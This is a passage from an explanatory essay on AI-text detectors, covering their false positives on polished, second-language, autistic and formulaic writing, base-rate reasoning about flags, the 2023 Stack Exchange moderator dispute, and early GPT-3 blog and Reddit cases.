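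The program described in *IdeaLens* tries to judge the ideas directly. On a scale from 0 to 100, it gave average scores of 4.1 to human peer reviews that a model had polished, 68.5 to reviews that a model had written from a person's notes, and 77.1 to reviews that a model had written from the paper alone. The score for reviews written from notes shows that the program does not clearly settle cases where both a person and a model contributed. Translation is another difficult case. According to *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* (2026), Pangram's own documentation puts machine translations outside the tool's scope, so its score is weak evidence about a translated essay.

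### A flag on a writer who had help

Current detectors may be unlikely to flag a writer who used a grammar tool only for corrections. Saha and colleagues found that light edits in the style of Grammarly, a popular writing assistant, were the only kind of polishing that did not produce a notable rate of "AI" labels. The risk rises when a writer asks a chatbot to improve the prose, because it may replace whole sentences. Many writers would call both "fixing my grammar", but that explains a flag much better if they used a chatbot.

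A human editor who works by hand should not cause a flag. *MixDetect*'s score hardly changed when one person edited another person's text. An editor who runs the manuscript through a chatbot can cause one, and the author may not know the chatbot was used. The novelist Mia Ballard gave a similar account when readers suspected that her book contained machine text. The detector scores only the final wording, so it cannot tell whether the author or the editor used the model.

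Whether help from a language model broke a rule depends on where the writer submitted the text. In 2025, the AI conference ICML banned reviewers from using language models, while the language-technology conference EMNLP allowed them for paraphrasing and proofreading. The same polished and flagged review would have been misconduct at ICML but acceptable at EMNLP. Saha and colleagues note that at a conference with 75,000 reviews, an error rate of 3% would mean 2,250 wrongful accusations. That figure assumes every review was polished, since the rate applies only to polished reviews. If a third were polished, there would still be 750 accusations over something the rules allowed.

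When a model has edited someone's writing, a detector can correctly flag that the model chose some of the words, but the flag can still be misleading as evidence of misconduct. Karr and colleagues point out that a score cannot show which edits the model made or how much of the analysis and effort was the author's.

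## Whose writing is wrongly flagged?

Detectors also flag people who wrote every word themselves, and some writers run a much higher risk than the average false positive rate suggests. Most of the research concerns people who write in a second language. Other studies cover autistic writers, scientific prose and famous old documents. One recurring cause is wording that a language model can easily predict.

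### Why plain writing can look machine-written

A perplexity-based detector flags a text when its words are predictable enough. The table gives invented probabilities for words in two sentences about a meal. Each is the chance a scoring model might give a word, based on the words before it.

| Plain sentence | Probability | Ornate sentence | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| The | 10% | The | 10% |
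| food | 2% | food | 2% |
| was | 25% | was | 25% |
| very | 8% | quietly | 0.02% |
| good | 25% | magnificent | 0.1% |
| **Perplexity** | **10** | **Perplexity** | **100** |

A detector that flags everything below 20 would flag the plain sentence and clear the ornate one, even if the same person wrote both. A fluent speaker can choose between them, but someone in their second year of English classes may know only how to write the plain one.

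### The TOEFL essays

Liang, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2023), in *GPT detectors are biased against non-native English writers*, tested whether this happens. In March 2023 they ran two sets of essays through seven public detectors: Originality.ai, Quill.org, Sapling, Crossplag, GPTZero, ZeroGPT and one from OpenAI. The first set was 91 practice essays for the TOEFL, an English test for non-native speakers, taken from a Chinese educational website and dated 2020 or earlier. The second was 88 essays by American eighth-graders, aged about 13 or 14.

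On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61.3% of the TOEFL essays (61.2% in the preprint) and about 5% of the American ones. The blog AI Weirdness, citing the study's chart, reports that individual detectors wrongly flagged between about 48% and 76% of the TOEFL essays and between 0% and 12% of the American ones.

Of the 91 TOEFL essays, 89 (97.8%) were flagged by at least one detector. Later accounts sometimes misreport this figure; *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* (2025), for example, gives it as the rate of a single detector, though none came close to it. For almost any of these essays, an accuser who tried one free detector after another could have found one that seemed to confirm the accusation.

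All seven detectors wrongly flagged the same 18 essays. If their errors had been independent, they would have agreed on about three at most, so something in the essays probably caused the shared errors. Those 18 had significantly lower perplexity than the rest.

The researchers then had ChatGPT change the vocabulary of both sets. It made the TOEFL essays sound more like a native speaker's and simplified the American essays as if a non-native speaker had written them.

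| Essays | Flagged as written | Flagged after the change |
|---|---|---|
| TOEFL, vocabulary enriched | 61.2% | 11.8% |
| American, vocabulary simplified | 5.2% | 56.7% |

The second row is weak evidence by itself, because ChatGPT chose some of the words in the simplified essays and the detectors may have picked up its style. But ChatGPT also reworked the TOEFL essays, and the detectors flagged those far less often afterward. It is hard to explain both results unless vocabulary affected the detectors. The results also mean that these detectors were more likely to flag a student who wrote without help than one who asked ChatGPT for better words.

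### Objections to the study

Liang and colleagues called their samples relatively small. With 91 essays, chance could move the 61% by about 10 percentage points either way, far less than the 56-point gap. The narrow choice of essays is a bigger problem, because all 91 came from one website and their writers differed from the American pupils in age, task and subject as well as in native language. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, make this objection to comparisons between groups of writers in general.

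The essays were also short. Turnitin, which sells a detector, replied in October 2023 that all 91 had fewer than 150 words, half of its 300-word minimum. The company ran its detector on up to 2,000 texts in each of four groups, split by whether the writer was a native speaker and whether the text had at least 300 words. On the longer texts, it found no statistically significant difference between native and non-native writers, and both groups had false positive rates slightly above its 1% target. On texts of 150 to 300 words, the gap was larger and the rates were significantly above the target. Turnitin was testing its own product, but the bias it found below its minimum length counts against the company.

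Liang and colleagues acknowledged that most of the seven detectors relied on GPT-2 and warned that detectors built on newer models might behave differently. In 2024, Yang Jiang and colleagues at ETS, which runs the GRE, an American graduate admissions test, trained their own detectors on GRE essays and reported accuracy close to 100%. Hao (2026), in *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment*, says the study used a large dataset and showed that carefully developed detectors "do not necessarily bias against non-native English speakers". Hao also works at ETS and was one of Jiang's co-authors.

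That result shows that bias is avoidable, but not that the detectors of 2023 avoided it. A testing organization knows the questions and has thousands of genuine answers from people with many native languages, so it can compare a plain essay with other people's plain essays on the same question. A teacher who pastes homework into a free website cannot make that comparison. Hao also warns that detectors may have different error rates for second-language writers.

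Detector companies have since retested the same 91 essays. The table puts their results next to the original average.

| Detector | TOEFL essays flagged | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Seven detectors, March 2023 | 61% on average | Liang and colleagues |
| GPTZero, updated model, October 2023 | 7.7% (7 essays) | Pangram, a competitor |
| The same, not counting "possible AI" | 1.1% (1 essay) | Pangram, a competitor |
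| Pangram, 2024 | 0% | Pangram itself |

The last three rows come from *Technical Report on the Pangram AI-Generated Text Classifier* (2024) by Emi and Spero, who work for Pangram. They kept the 91 essays out of the training data, but no flags in 91 essays is compatible with a true rate of up to about 3%. Their larger tests are more informative. Pangram flagged none of 3,907 essays by American school pupils learning English, and about five (0.09%) of 5,600 essays by students at Asian universities.

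### Mistakes in grammar work the other way

Second-language writing is not always more predictable. *Different Time, Different Language* (Al Ali, Helcl and Libovický, 2026) repeated the comparison in Czech, with 450 essays by learners and 450 by native-speaking pupils. It also remeasured Liang and colleagues' English essays, using a small Llama model in place of GPT-2. The paper reports average surprise per token, which the table converts to approximate perplexity.

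| Language | Non-native writers | Native writers |
|---|---|---|
| English (the essays of Liang and colleagues) | 12 | 20 |
| Czech | 32 | 24 |

The learners' writing was more predictable in English, as Liang and colleagues had found, but less predictable in Czech. Al Ali and colleagues attribute the difference to small vocabularies, which make text more predictable, and grammatical mistakes, which make it less so. Suppose the diner in the example above had written "The food were very good", and the model gave "were" a probability of 0.5%. The perplexity would rise from 10 to about 22, and the detector would classify the sentence as human-written. Czech words change their endings far more than English words do, so learners have many more chances to make mistakes.

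Al Ali and colleagues also ran three kinds of detector on the Czech essays and found no systematic bias against learners. The simplest, which weighs the words a text contains, wrongly flagged 8.7% of the learners' essays and 6.2% of the native pupils', a difference that could easily be due to chance.

If mistakes protect a writer from being flagged, correcting them could raise the risk. Park and colleagues tested this on about 105,000 texts, mostly academic papers and application essays, that non-native writers had sent to Wordvice, an English editing company, between 2018 and 2022. They had both the original and the professionally edited version of each text. The table shows four of the 13 detectors tested.

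| Detector | Originals flagged | Edited versions flagged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's GPT-2 detector (RoBERTa) | 93.1% | 93.9% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 25.2% | 31.6% |
| MAGE, a trained classifier | 16.7% | 7.6% |
| Binoculars | 0.0% | 0.1% |

The rates are weak evidence. Park and colleagues converted every detector's score to a scale from 0 to 1 and flagged anything above 0.5, even if that cut-off didn't suit the detector, and four simple statistical tests flagged nearly everything. The study had no native writers for comparison and no commercial detectors, and one of its authors works at Wordvice. The changes after editing are more informative because each text is compared with its own unedited version. Editing raised Fast-DetectGPT's scores and lowered MAGE's. A writer who pays for professional editing therefore can't know whether it will raise or lower the score without knowing which detector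 will be used.

This also fits what Liang and colleagues saw. ChatGPT had replaced plain words with rarer ones, which raised perplexity. Wordvice's editors also corrected errors, which tends to lower perplexity.

### Autistic writers

Autistic people have reported that readers and detectors mistake their writing for a machine's. Chambers and Kelley (2025), in *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated*, tested the claim on 59,947 Reddit posts. The posts came from 13 forums for autistic people and 12 general forums with similar content, such as long personal stories and requests for advice. The researchers kept one post per author, dropped posts under 1,000 characters, and ran the rest through OpenAI's GPT-2 detector.

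| Posts | Autism forums flagged | General forums flagged |
|---|---|---|
| All 59,947 | 1.9% | 1.5% |
| 33,216 longer posts, each cut to 300 words | 1.7% | 1.2% |

The second test was needed because posts in the autism forums were shorter on average, and the detector flagged short posts more often. With post length held equal and after adjusting for date, perplexity and sentence length, posts in the autism forums had 50% higher odds of being flagged. The absolute difference was about five extra flags per thousand posts.

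Predictable wording does not explain it, because perplexity in the autism group was about the same as in the general group, or slightly higher. Chambers and Kelley note that descriptions of autistic language mention repetition and formality but also unusual phrasing, whose effects on perplexity could offset each other.

The main weakness is that nobody knows which authors were autistic. Parents post in autism forums, and many autistic people, some of them undiagnosed, post in general ones. The researchers removed posts that mentioned autism alongside phrases like "my daughter", and removed authors from the general group if they also appeared in the autism forums, but such filters miss many cases. Random mixing usually shrinks a real difference, so Chambers and Kelley suspect that the true gap is larger. But the forums also differ in subject, and a detector might react to the vocabulary of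 diagnosis and therapy, whoever wrote it. Some of the posts were recent enough for a machine to have written them, so some flags may be correct.

The study used one detector from 2019, so its result can't be applied to commercial tools. Chambers and Kelley briefly tried a second free detector, which returned the same scores to two decimal places and may have been running the same OpenAI model under another name. If so, agreement between the two would not be independent evidence against a writer.

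### Formulaic prose and famous documents

The kind of text can matter far more than the kind of writer. OpenAI's GPT-2 detector flagged under 2% of Reddit posts in the autism study but 93% of the academic and application texts in Park and colleagues' study. That difference is much larger than the gap between the two groups of Reddit users, though some of it may come from how each team set up the detector.

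Al Ali and colleagues found a similar effect in Czech. Their word-weighing program, trained on news, magazines, non-fiction and fiction, wrongly flagged about 1% of human texts of the same kind, but 80% of university thesis abstracts from 2020 and 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Abstracts have a fixed structure and set phrases, and the program's training data included few human texts like them. The abstracts were also easy to predict, with a perplexity of about 10, compared with about 27 for the human texts in the training set and 8 or 9 for the machine ones.

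People write this way on purpose when the form demands it, as in legal documents, manuals and literature reviews. *Large Language Models and Forensic Linguistics* cites research that found literature reviews particularly prone to false flags, and other work in which detectors flagged up to 8% of human-written medical manuscripts for some types of journal. But in Epoch AI's test of three commercial detectors, Originality.ai flagged only one of the 165 human-written scientific passages, and the other two flagged none.

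Detectors can also flag famous documents. In April 2023, a screenshot spread online in which GPTZero labeled part of the US Constitution "likely to be written entirely by AI". Ars Technica's *Why AI detectors think the US Constitution was written by AI* (2023) reports that ZeroGPT also flagged the passage, OpenAI's classifier rated it unclear, and passages from the Bible gave similar results. Edward Tian, who created GPTZero, attributed the result to how often the Constitution appears in the text that models learn from.

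A language model can predict nearly every word of a passage that appeared thousands of times in its training data. After "in Order to form a more perfect", it gives "Union" a probability close to 100%. If it gave every word a probability of 90%, the perplexity would be 1.1, far lower than for the new text that models usually write. A perplexity detector measures how well a model predicts a passage, so it can't distinguish text the model would have written from text it was trained on. DetectGPT has the same weakness, since changing any word of a memorized passage makes the passage less probable. Emi and Spero cite the Declaration of Independence as a text on which such methods fail.

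This explanation covers only text that was copied widely before the scoring model's training. A flag on a forgotten novel from 1950 needs another explanation, such as plain style or an unfamiliar genre. Any flag on a book that predates language models is certainly wrong.

### Have newer detectors removed the bias?

The best commercial detectors seem to have removed most of the bias against people learning English, at least on essays. Pangram's training method helps explain how. The company trains a first version of its classifier, runs it on a large pool of human writing, and collects the texts it wrongly flags. It then has language models write counterparts to those texts, adds both to the training data, and trains again. If the first version wrongly flags learners' plainly written essays, the next version is trained on many such essays labeled "human".

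The method works only for kinds of writing that the pool contains. When Emi and Spero left all email out of the training data, the classifier wrongly flagged 0.8% of emails from Enron, an American energy company whose messages became public after its collapse. After they added Enron emails to the training data, it made no errors on 1,000 others. People whose kind of writing is rare in public collections may likewise be wrongly flagged more often.

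Free detectors still seem to wrongly flag English learners more often than other pupils. *BAID* (Basu, Zhang and Raheja, 2025) tested four openly available detectors on American school essays with information about each pupil. If its recall figures mean the share of human essays a detector cleared, Desklib, the most accurate of the four on these essays, wrongly flagged about 23% of those by pupils learning English and 15% of the others. The other three did worse overall and also flagged learners more often. Desklib flagged 35% of the essays by American Indian and Alaska Native pupils, against 14% for white pupils, though the first group had only 184 essays. All three authors work for Superhuman, the company behind Grammarly, which offers its own detector.

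High figures from older tools are still cited alongside these. *The impact of generative artificial intelligence tools on assessment equity*, a review of research on medical students, gives median false positive rates of 55.7% for non-native writers and 3.2% for native ones across six experiments. It concludes that a non-native student is about 17 times as likely to face a false accusation on a single submission. That ratio describes the detectors in those experiments, so it might be about right for a student flagged by a free website in 2023 but would badly mislead one flagged by Pangram this year.

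Even a detector with a very low average false positive rate can be unreliable for a particular person. Suppose a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the essays by 990 students and 30% of the essays by ten others, whose style resembles a machine's. Its average false positive rate is 0.4%. But if each student hands in five essays, and the errors are independent for each student, each of the ten has an 83% chance of at least one flag, compared with 0.5% for each of the other 990. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) reports very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on university application essays from before ChatGPT. The rates rose when the researchers counted applicants with at least one flagged essay, and were much higher when "mixed" verdicts also counted as flags.

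Testing a writer's older work can show whether a detector flags that person unusually often, which an average error rate can't. Chambers and Kelley describe two academics, Gegg-Harrison and Quarterman, who ran their own writing through several popular detectors and got far more false flags than the makers' figures suggest. Anyone with a dozen texts from before 2020, similar in kind and length to the disputed one, can run them through the detector that flagged it. If it flags four of the twelve, its published error rate doesn't show how often it wrongly flags that writer.

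## How likely is it that a flagged author used a machine?

Researchers measure a detector's error rates on texts whose origin they already know, but someone who has just flagged a text is trying to find out its origin. Subtracting the error rate from 100% doesn't give the probability that a flagged author used a machine. If a detector wrongly flags 9% of human texts, that probability can be far from 91%.

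OpenAI's 2023 classifier caught 26% of machine texts and wrongly flagged 9% of human ones. If a university ran it on 1,000 essays, 100 of them machine-written, it would flag 26 of the machine essays and 81 of the 900 human ones. Only 26 of the 107 flagged essays, or 24%, would be machine-written. Most flagged students would be innocent because there were nine times as many human essays as machine ones.

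### Bayes' rule

Bayes' rule gives the general calculation. It is simplest with odds, the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a chance of 10% is odds of 1 to 9:

odds after the flag = odds before the flag × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the true positive rate divided by the false positive rate. For OpenAI's classifier, it is 26/9, or about 2.9. The odds before the flag depend on the base rate, which is the share of machine-written texts in the group the flagged text came from.

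| Base rate | Odds before | Odds after a flag | Chance of machine text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.010 | 0.029 | 3% |
| 10% | 0.11 | 0.32 | 24% |
| 50% | 1 | 2.9 | 74% |

A teacher learned even less when the classifier did not flag a text. The lack of a flag multiplied the odds of machine authorship by 0.74/0.91, or about 0.8, so at a base rate of 50% an unflagged essay still had a 45% chance of being machine-written.

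Even an accurate detector can be wrong about most of the essays it flags when machine text is rare. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes an imaginary detector that correctly classifies 95% of machine essays and 95% of human ones. If 1% of 10,000 essays are machine-written, it correctly flags 95 and wrongly flags 495, so a flagged essay has a 16% chance of being machine-written. If half the essays are machine-written, that chance is 95%. A teacher therefore can't judge how far to trust a flag from a headline accuracy such as the "up to 95%" that Stanford HAI's *Human Writer or AI?* (2023) gave for DetectGPT.

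### A score of 98%

Many detectors show a percentage, and a teacher who sees "98% AI-generated" will probably take it as the chance that a machine wrote the essay. Schnell points out that the number may instead be, for example, the share of sentences that look machine-written or a model's raw score on a scale from 0 to 100.

Even a detector score that really is a probability depends on the mix of texts the maker used to calibrate it. If half of those texts were machine-written, a score of 98% means odds of 49 to 1, and because the starting odds were even, the likelihood ratio is also 49. In a class where 1% of essays are machine-written, the same score gives odds of 49 to 99, or a 33% chance that the essay is machine-written.

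*Policy-Conditioned AI-Use Detection* (2026), a proposal for academic publishing, recommends replacing "AI detected" with a report that states the assumed base rate, the evidence used and missing, and the resulting probability. Its example report gives a 0.38 probability of prohibited drafting, which makes it less likely than not, and notes that the method is poorly calibrated for reviews of under 300 words.

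### Where the base rate comes from

Nobody can look up the base rate for a disputed text, but some evidence usually narrows it down, and the date matters most. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, and before then few people had used a language model to write anything. In *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized*, a study of 7,462 applications to an American public policy master's program, GPTZero flagged virtually no essays from 2020 to 2022. By 2025, 56% of applicants submitted at least one flagged essay, although the program banned AI use.

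The base rate also depends on whether one counts applicants or essays. Each applicant wrote five essays, and those who used AI in 2023 and 2024 submitted 2.3 machine-written ones on average. If that average held in 2025, when more than half of the applicants used a machine, about a quarter of the essays were machine-written, and that is the base rate for a flag on one essay.

An institution that scans everything can also estimate its own base rate from the share of texts flagged:

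base rate = (share flagged − false positive rate) / (true positive rate − false positive rate)

If OpenAI's classifier had flagged 12% of a large year group's essays, the estimated share of machine-written essays would be (12 − 9)/(26 − 9), or about 18%. If it had flagged 9%, the best estimate would be zero, and every flag would probably be a mistake. In a single class, chance variation would make this estimate unreliable.

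Base rates also differ between groups. In the admissions study, GPTZero flagged at least one essay from 69% of international applicants and 39% of domestic ones in 2025. The researchers found no sign that it wrongly flagged international applicants more often than domestic ones before ChatGPT, so the gap probably reflects real use. But if an accuser applies the group's base rate to one person, a student who wrote every word starts under heavier suspicion because of what other students did. An accuser who does this should at least say so.

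### When the detector almost never errs

Pangram 4.1 flagged none of Desai and colleagues' 9,687 human documents, but its actual false-positive rate could plausibly be as high as about 0.03%. At that rate, a test of this size would still find no errors about one time in twenty. Pangram caught 97% of machine texts, so with a 0.03% false-positive rate it would flag a machine text about 3,200 times as often as a human one. If 1% of the texts checked were machine-written, a flagged text would then have a 97% chance of being machine-written.

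That figure holds only if the disputed text resembles the trusted, unpolished English documents in the test. The false positive rate for some other kind of text could be many times higher without a single error appearing in the test. The table keeps the 97% catch rate and changes only the false positive rate:

| False positive rate for this kind of text | Base rate 1% | Base rate 10% | Base rate 50% |
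|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03% | 97% | 99.7% | Over 99.9% |
| 0.5% | 66% | 96% | 99.5% |
| 5% | 16% | 68% | 95% |

With a good detector, the calculation therefore depends more on whether the published error rate applies to this author than on the base rate. If the error rate is 0.03%, a flag is strong evidence in every column. If it is 5%, a flag on a text from a group that rarely uses machines is more likely wrong than right. Detectors and models also change, and Jabarian and Imas recommend regular public audits, like the stress tests that regulators run on banks.

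### Scanning many texts

An accuser who runs an author's whole back catalogue through a detector is more likely to get a false flag than one who checks a single text. If the detector wrongly flags 1% of human texts and its errors are independent, the chance that it flags at least one of 100 human texts is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%.

Finding at least one flagged text among an author's 100 is almost worthless as evidence that the author used a machine for any of them. Suppose the detector catches 97% of machine texts and wrongly flags 1% of human ones. The chance of at least one flag is 99% if a machine wrote one of the texts and 63% if the author never used a machine, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.6. If an accuser publishes the one flagged text without mentioning the 99 that passed, readers will take the flag for a result with a likelihood ratio of 97.

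A lower false-positive rate helps, but scanning more texts can cancel the benefit. At a rate of 0.03%, the chance of at least one false flag among 100 human texts is about 3%. A magazine that scanned 10,000 human submissions at the same rate would expect about three false flags.

### Why errors cluster by author

The 63% figure holds only if errors are independent, but texts by one person share that person's vocabulary, subjects and habits. Suppose 100 human texts came from ten authors, ten each, and that a detector flags everything by one author in a hundred and nothing by the others. The average false positive rate is still 1%. The chance of any false flag among the ten authors falls to about 10%, but a falsely flagged author has all ten texts flagged and so looks guilty repeatedly.

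*AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* (2026) gives a mathematical reason why this can happen. Suppose the total variation distance between a student's writing and a model's is 0.05. A detector's flag rates on the two can differ by at most that distance, so any detector that catches 80% of the model's texts must also flag at least 75% of the student's. If 10% of students write this much like the model, the detector's average false positive rate is at least 7.5%.

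The theorem is sound, but the 10% is an assumption. The paper cites Liang and colleagues' TOEFL essays as a sign that many second-language writers produce text existing detectors can't tell from a model's. Detectors in 2023 did fail on those essays, but Pangram later correctly classified them all as human. By the same theorem, Pangram's record on Desai and colleagues' human documents implies that at most about 0.03% of those documents came from writers that close to a model.

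Clustering matters most when an accuser checks a second text by the same author. In the invented class, the detector wrongly flags 0.1% of the essays by 990 students and 30% of the essays by the other ten, an average of 0.4%. If every student writes one essay without help, it should wrongly flag about four, about three of them by the ten. A student with one false flag therefore has about a 23% chance of a false flag on the next essay. If the detector catches 97% of machine texts, the second flag has a likelihood ratio of about 4, compared with about 240 if calculated from the average error rate.

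### A second detector, or a reader who already suspects

Likelihood ratios multiply only when the evidence is independent both for human texts and for machine texts. Two independent classifiers as good as OpenAI's, each with a ratio of about 2.9, would have a combined ratio of about 8.3. At a base rate of 10%, two flags would then mean a 48% chance of machine text. If the second classifier always repeated the first one's verdict, the chance would stay at 24%. Real pairs fall somewhere between, and the overlap can be large, since all seven detectors made some of the same errors on the TOEFL essays.

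A reader's suspicion can be treated the same way. In the admissions study, five admissions officers each judged up to 100 essays, half of them probably machine-written according to GPTZero. Of the essays the officers placed on the "AI" side of a six-point scale, GPTZero had classified 68% as machine-written, which gives a likelihood ratio of about 2. If an officer suspects an essay and OpenAI's 2023 classifier then flags it, the two together could raise the probability of machine use from a 10% base rate to about 40%, but only if they depend on different features of the text. If both depend on smooth, predictable sentences, the flag adds little evidence.

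Editors can also easily count their suspicion twice. An editor who checks only suspicious-looking stories is right to start from a higher base rate than for a random story. But that base rate already includes the editor's suspicion, so the editor can't then count the suspicion as independent evidence alongside the detector's result.

### The Stack Exchange dispute

In 2023, Stack Exchange and its elected volunteer moderators fought over these quantities. The company runs a network of question-and-answer sites, the best known of which is Stack Overflow, for programmers. On 5 December 2022, within a week of ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow's moderators banned machine-written answers, and the company allowed them to suspend people for a first offence.

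On 29 May 2023, Stack Exchange privately told moderators to stop. Its policy, which it published two months later (Stack Exchange, 2023), reported a survey in which detectors wrongly flagged 32% (±6 points) of posts from before ChatGPT. The rate was about 12% when the company required several detectors to flag a post, and about 50% when a flag from either of two was enough. Independent errors would have given about 10% and 54%, so these detectors' errors overlapped little more than chance would predict, though the margins of error are wide.

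The 50% was the share of human posts that were flagged, but the policy described it as the share of flags that could be wrong. The company later estimated that machines had written about 2.5% of Stack Overflow's answers in early 2023. At that base rate, a rule that flagged an answer when either detector did would have been wrong in about 95% of its flags, even if it had caught every machine answer.

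Moderators could now suspend someone only if the person had "freely given" an admission of using GPT for that contribution. Leftover chatbot phrases in an answer counted as an admission. The company also reported that Pakistan received 3.6 times as many GPT suspensions as its share of participation would imply, and the United States 0.6 times as many. It blamed biased detectors. One user replied that GPT use might be more common in some countries. The ratios can't settle this, because they depend on both the detectors' error rates and the share of people using GPT in each country. Running the detectors on each country's posts from before ChatGPT would have separated the two.

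In June 2023, Philippe, who led the company's community team, set out its case in *GPT on the platform*. Given 500 human answers of at least 400 characters, a public detector scored about 18% above 0.5 and about 8% above 0.9. The company said it would consider a detector, human or automated, only if its false positive rate was below 2%. Even at 2%, the company would have expected about 150 wrong suspensions on Stack Overflow in the previous six months.

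The 150 makes sense only if 1 in 50 is the share of suspensions that are wrong, which implies about 7,500 suspensions. The same rate would be far worse if it were the share of human answers wrongly flagged. The company estimated that about 700 answers a week were machine-written in early 2023, or 2.5% of the total, which implies about 28,000 answers a week. A detector that wrongly flagged 2% of the human answers would have produced about 550 false flags a week and at most 700 correct ones.

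Philippe's main argument was that the moderators must be making many mistakes, because there were too few machine answers to explain the suspensions. Among people who posted three or more answers in a week, the share suspended within three weeks had risen from 0.4% to 6.6%. If each of the suspended people had posted three machine answers, Stack Overflow would have received at least 330 a week. The company estimated that it received 70 to 100, based on how often its software had saved drafts as people typed, since someone who pastes a finished answer leaves few drafts.

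The gap is weaker evidence than it looks. The 330 counts three machine answers for each of about 110 people, but moderators could suspend someone for a single one. If each person had pasted one answer and written the other two, there would have been about 110 machine answers, close to the company's own estimate. The draft count could also miss people who pasted an answer and then edited it on the site. Philippe acknowledged that the share of wrong suspensions might still be small. The company could not list any mistakes, because it had no reliable way to check who had written an answer.

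Many moderators denied relying on detectors, saying they also weighed how quickly someone posted, sudden changes in style, and the person's other answers. The company's public statement, *What is the network policy regarding AI Generated content?*, ruled out guesses based on writing style and behaviour because the company could not confirm that they worked. On 5 June, moderators announced a strike. Their collective statement, quoted in IT Brew's *Stack Overflow moderators strike after being told to let the ChatGPT flow* (2023), warned that machine answers would eventually "drive the value of the sites to zero".

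The dispute over detection was only one cause of the strike. *AI Didn't Start the Fire* (Wu, Ajmani and colleagues, 2025), based on 2,070 messages and 14 interviews, traced the strike to years of declining trust in how the company made decisions. The two sides reached an agreement on 2 August. Stack Exchange then withdrew the policy, and Philippe apologized to moderators who had read it as an accusation of racism. Under the interim rules, a moderator needed one strong sign of machine writing or several weak ones. The list of signs stayed secret so that people could not use it to avoid detection. Three independent signs that each triple the odds would together raise them 27-fold, but weak signs that share a cause would add much less.

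The agreement also called for a test of moderators' accuracy. In September 2023, the company showed them screenshots of Stack Overflow answers and of answers by GPT-4, without the question or the author's history. Moderators objected that they never worked that way and that most of the machine answers they saw in their work came from the free version of ChatGPT. So volunteers built their own test, a copy of a question-and-answer site where people could see the question, the timing and the author's other posts. Its human answers came from sites that had closed years before ChatGPT was released, and most of its machine answers came from GPT-3.5, Bing and Google's Bard.

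Between November 2023 and January 2024, 33 people, 11 of them current moderators, made 1,310 judgments on 40 posts. Moderators did no better than other users. The table uses the published counts to compare two kinds of verdict and shows what each would mean at the 2.5% base rate of early 2023.

| Verdict | Machine posts | Human posts | Likelihood ratio | Chance of machine text at 2.5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
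| "AI-generated", with or without human editing | 73% | 6% | 12 | 23% |
| "AI-generated", with confidence of 4 or 5 out of 5 | 44% | 1% | 41 | 51% |

The confident verdicts would have met the company's 1-in-50 limit, and they were far stronger evidence than a flag from OpenAI's classifier. But for a post picked at random in early 2023, a confident verdict would have been right only slightly more than half the time. Moderators usually looked at posts that had already attracted suspicion, which were more likely to be machine-written.

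The 1% is also uncertain. It comes from seven judgments on 20 human posts, too few to include many kinds of writers, and the volunteers may have been unusually good at the task.

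## What sets off a public accusation?

Unlike Stack Overflow's moderators, who had rules to follow and took part in a test of their accuracy, most people who accuse a writer in a comment thread or a review have no rules and have not been tested. A small early example comes from a thread on LessWrong, a discussion site about reasoning and artificial intelligence, in the site's first years, long before GPT-3.

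A user had posted *Quantifying ethicality of human actions*, a loose history of attempts to measure right and wrong. According to its introduction, an anonymous author had put the text on Wikipedia, which later removed it. Commenters disliked the text. One listed its errors about Kant and Buddhism, another compared its hedging to the bad prose George Orwell collected, and a third said they had skimmed it all before recognizing it as "botspam". A fourth wrote "I can't help but think this is machine-generated" and looked for software to check.

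The commenter ran the post through an Indiana University tool for spotting fake scientific papers, which gave it a 35% chance of being authentic. The commenter then tested the latest post by Robin Hanson, an economist with a well-known blog, and it scored 16%. Because a post by a known human had scored lower than the suspected one, the commenter doubted the tool. Other users found that pasting several posts together raised the score. In their tests, the tool labeled two of three other LessWrong posts inauthentic, while one user's old philosophy papers scored around 80%.

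Before accusing anyone, someone can also test the detector on texts known to be human-written, of the same kind and length as the suspected one. Testing a single text may reveal a bad detector, but passing that test isn't enough to show that a detector is good. A detector that wrongly flags one human blog post in five would clear a single post 80% of the time, but it would clear all of twelve only about 7% of the time.

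The LessWrong commenter voiced the suspicion before testing the tool, which was the wrong order. The mistake did little harm, since the doubts appeared in the same comment thread, but a reader who saw only the first comment would have missed them.

### Two GPT-3 writers in 2020

In the summer of 2020, some people read GPT-3 text without knowing it. Liam Porr, a computer science student at the University of California, Berkeley, wanted to show that the model could pass for a human writer. OpenAI had not given him access. *A college kid’s fake, AI-generated blog fooled tens of thousands* (Hao, 2020) describes how he found a PhD student who had it and wrote a script for the student to run. The script gave GPT-3 a headline and an introduction, GPT-3 returned several complete posts, and Porr copied one into a blog under the name Adolos.

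The first post on Porr's blog advised unproductive people to stop overthinking. It reached the top of Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, with nearly 200 upvotes and more than 70 comments. According to TechTalks' *An AI-written blog highlights bad human judgment on GPT-3* (2020), the blog had 26,000 views in a week. A few commenters correctly guessed that GPT-3 was the author, but by Porr's account other users voted their comments down.

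The other users had some reason to be sceptical. Few people could use GPT-3 at the time, so text written by it was rare and most such guesses would have been wrong.

The 26,000 views make the episode look like stronger evidence about readers than it is. Most visitors had no reason to wonder who wrote the post, and an upvote may mean only that someone liked the headline. Porr also wrote the opening prompt and chose the best of several outputs.

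Readers did catch another GPT-3 writer that autumn. An account called thegentlemetre spent more than a week answering questions on AskReddit, a forum with over 30 million users. The Next Web's *Someone let a GPT-3 bot loose on Reddit* (2020) tells how they traced it:

1. The account posted about once a minute, and a Reddit user expressed disbelief at how long its answers were and how fast they came. That post caught the attention of Philip Winston, a writer.
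2. Winston read through the account's answers, which reminded him of GPT-3, and raised the suspicion on a forum about the model.
3. Another user noticed that the answers were built like those of Philosopher AI, an app that ran on GPT-3. Gizmodo adds that they tended to be six paragraphs long, the most the app would produce.
4. The app's developer, Murat Ayfer, confirmed that the answers came from it. Someone had found a way around the check that was supposed to keep automated users out.

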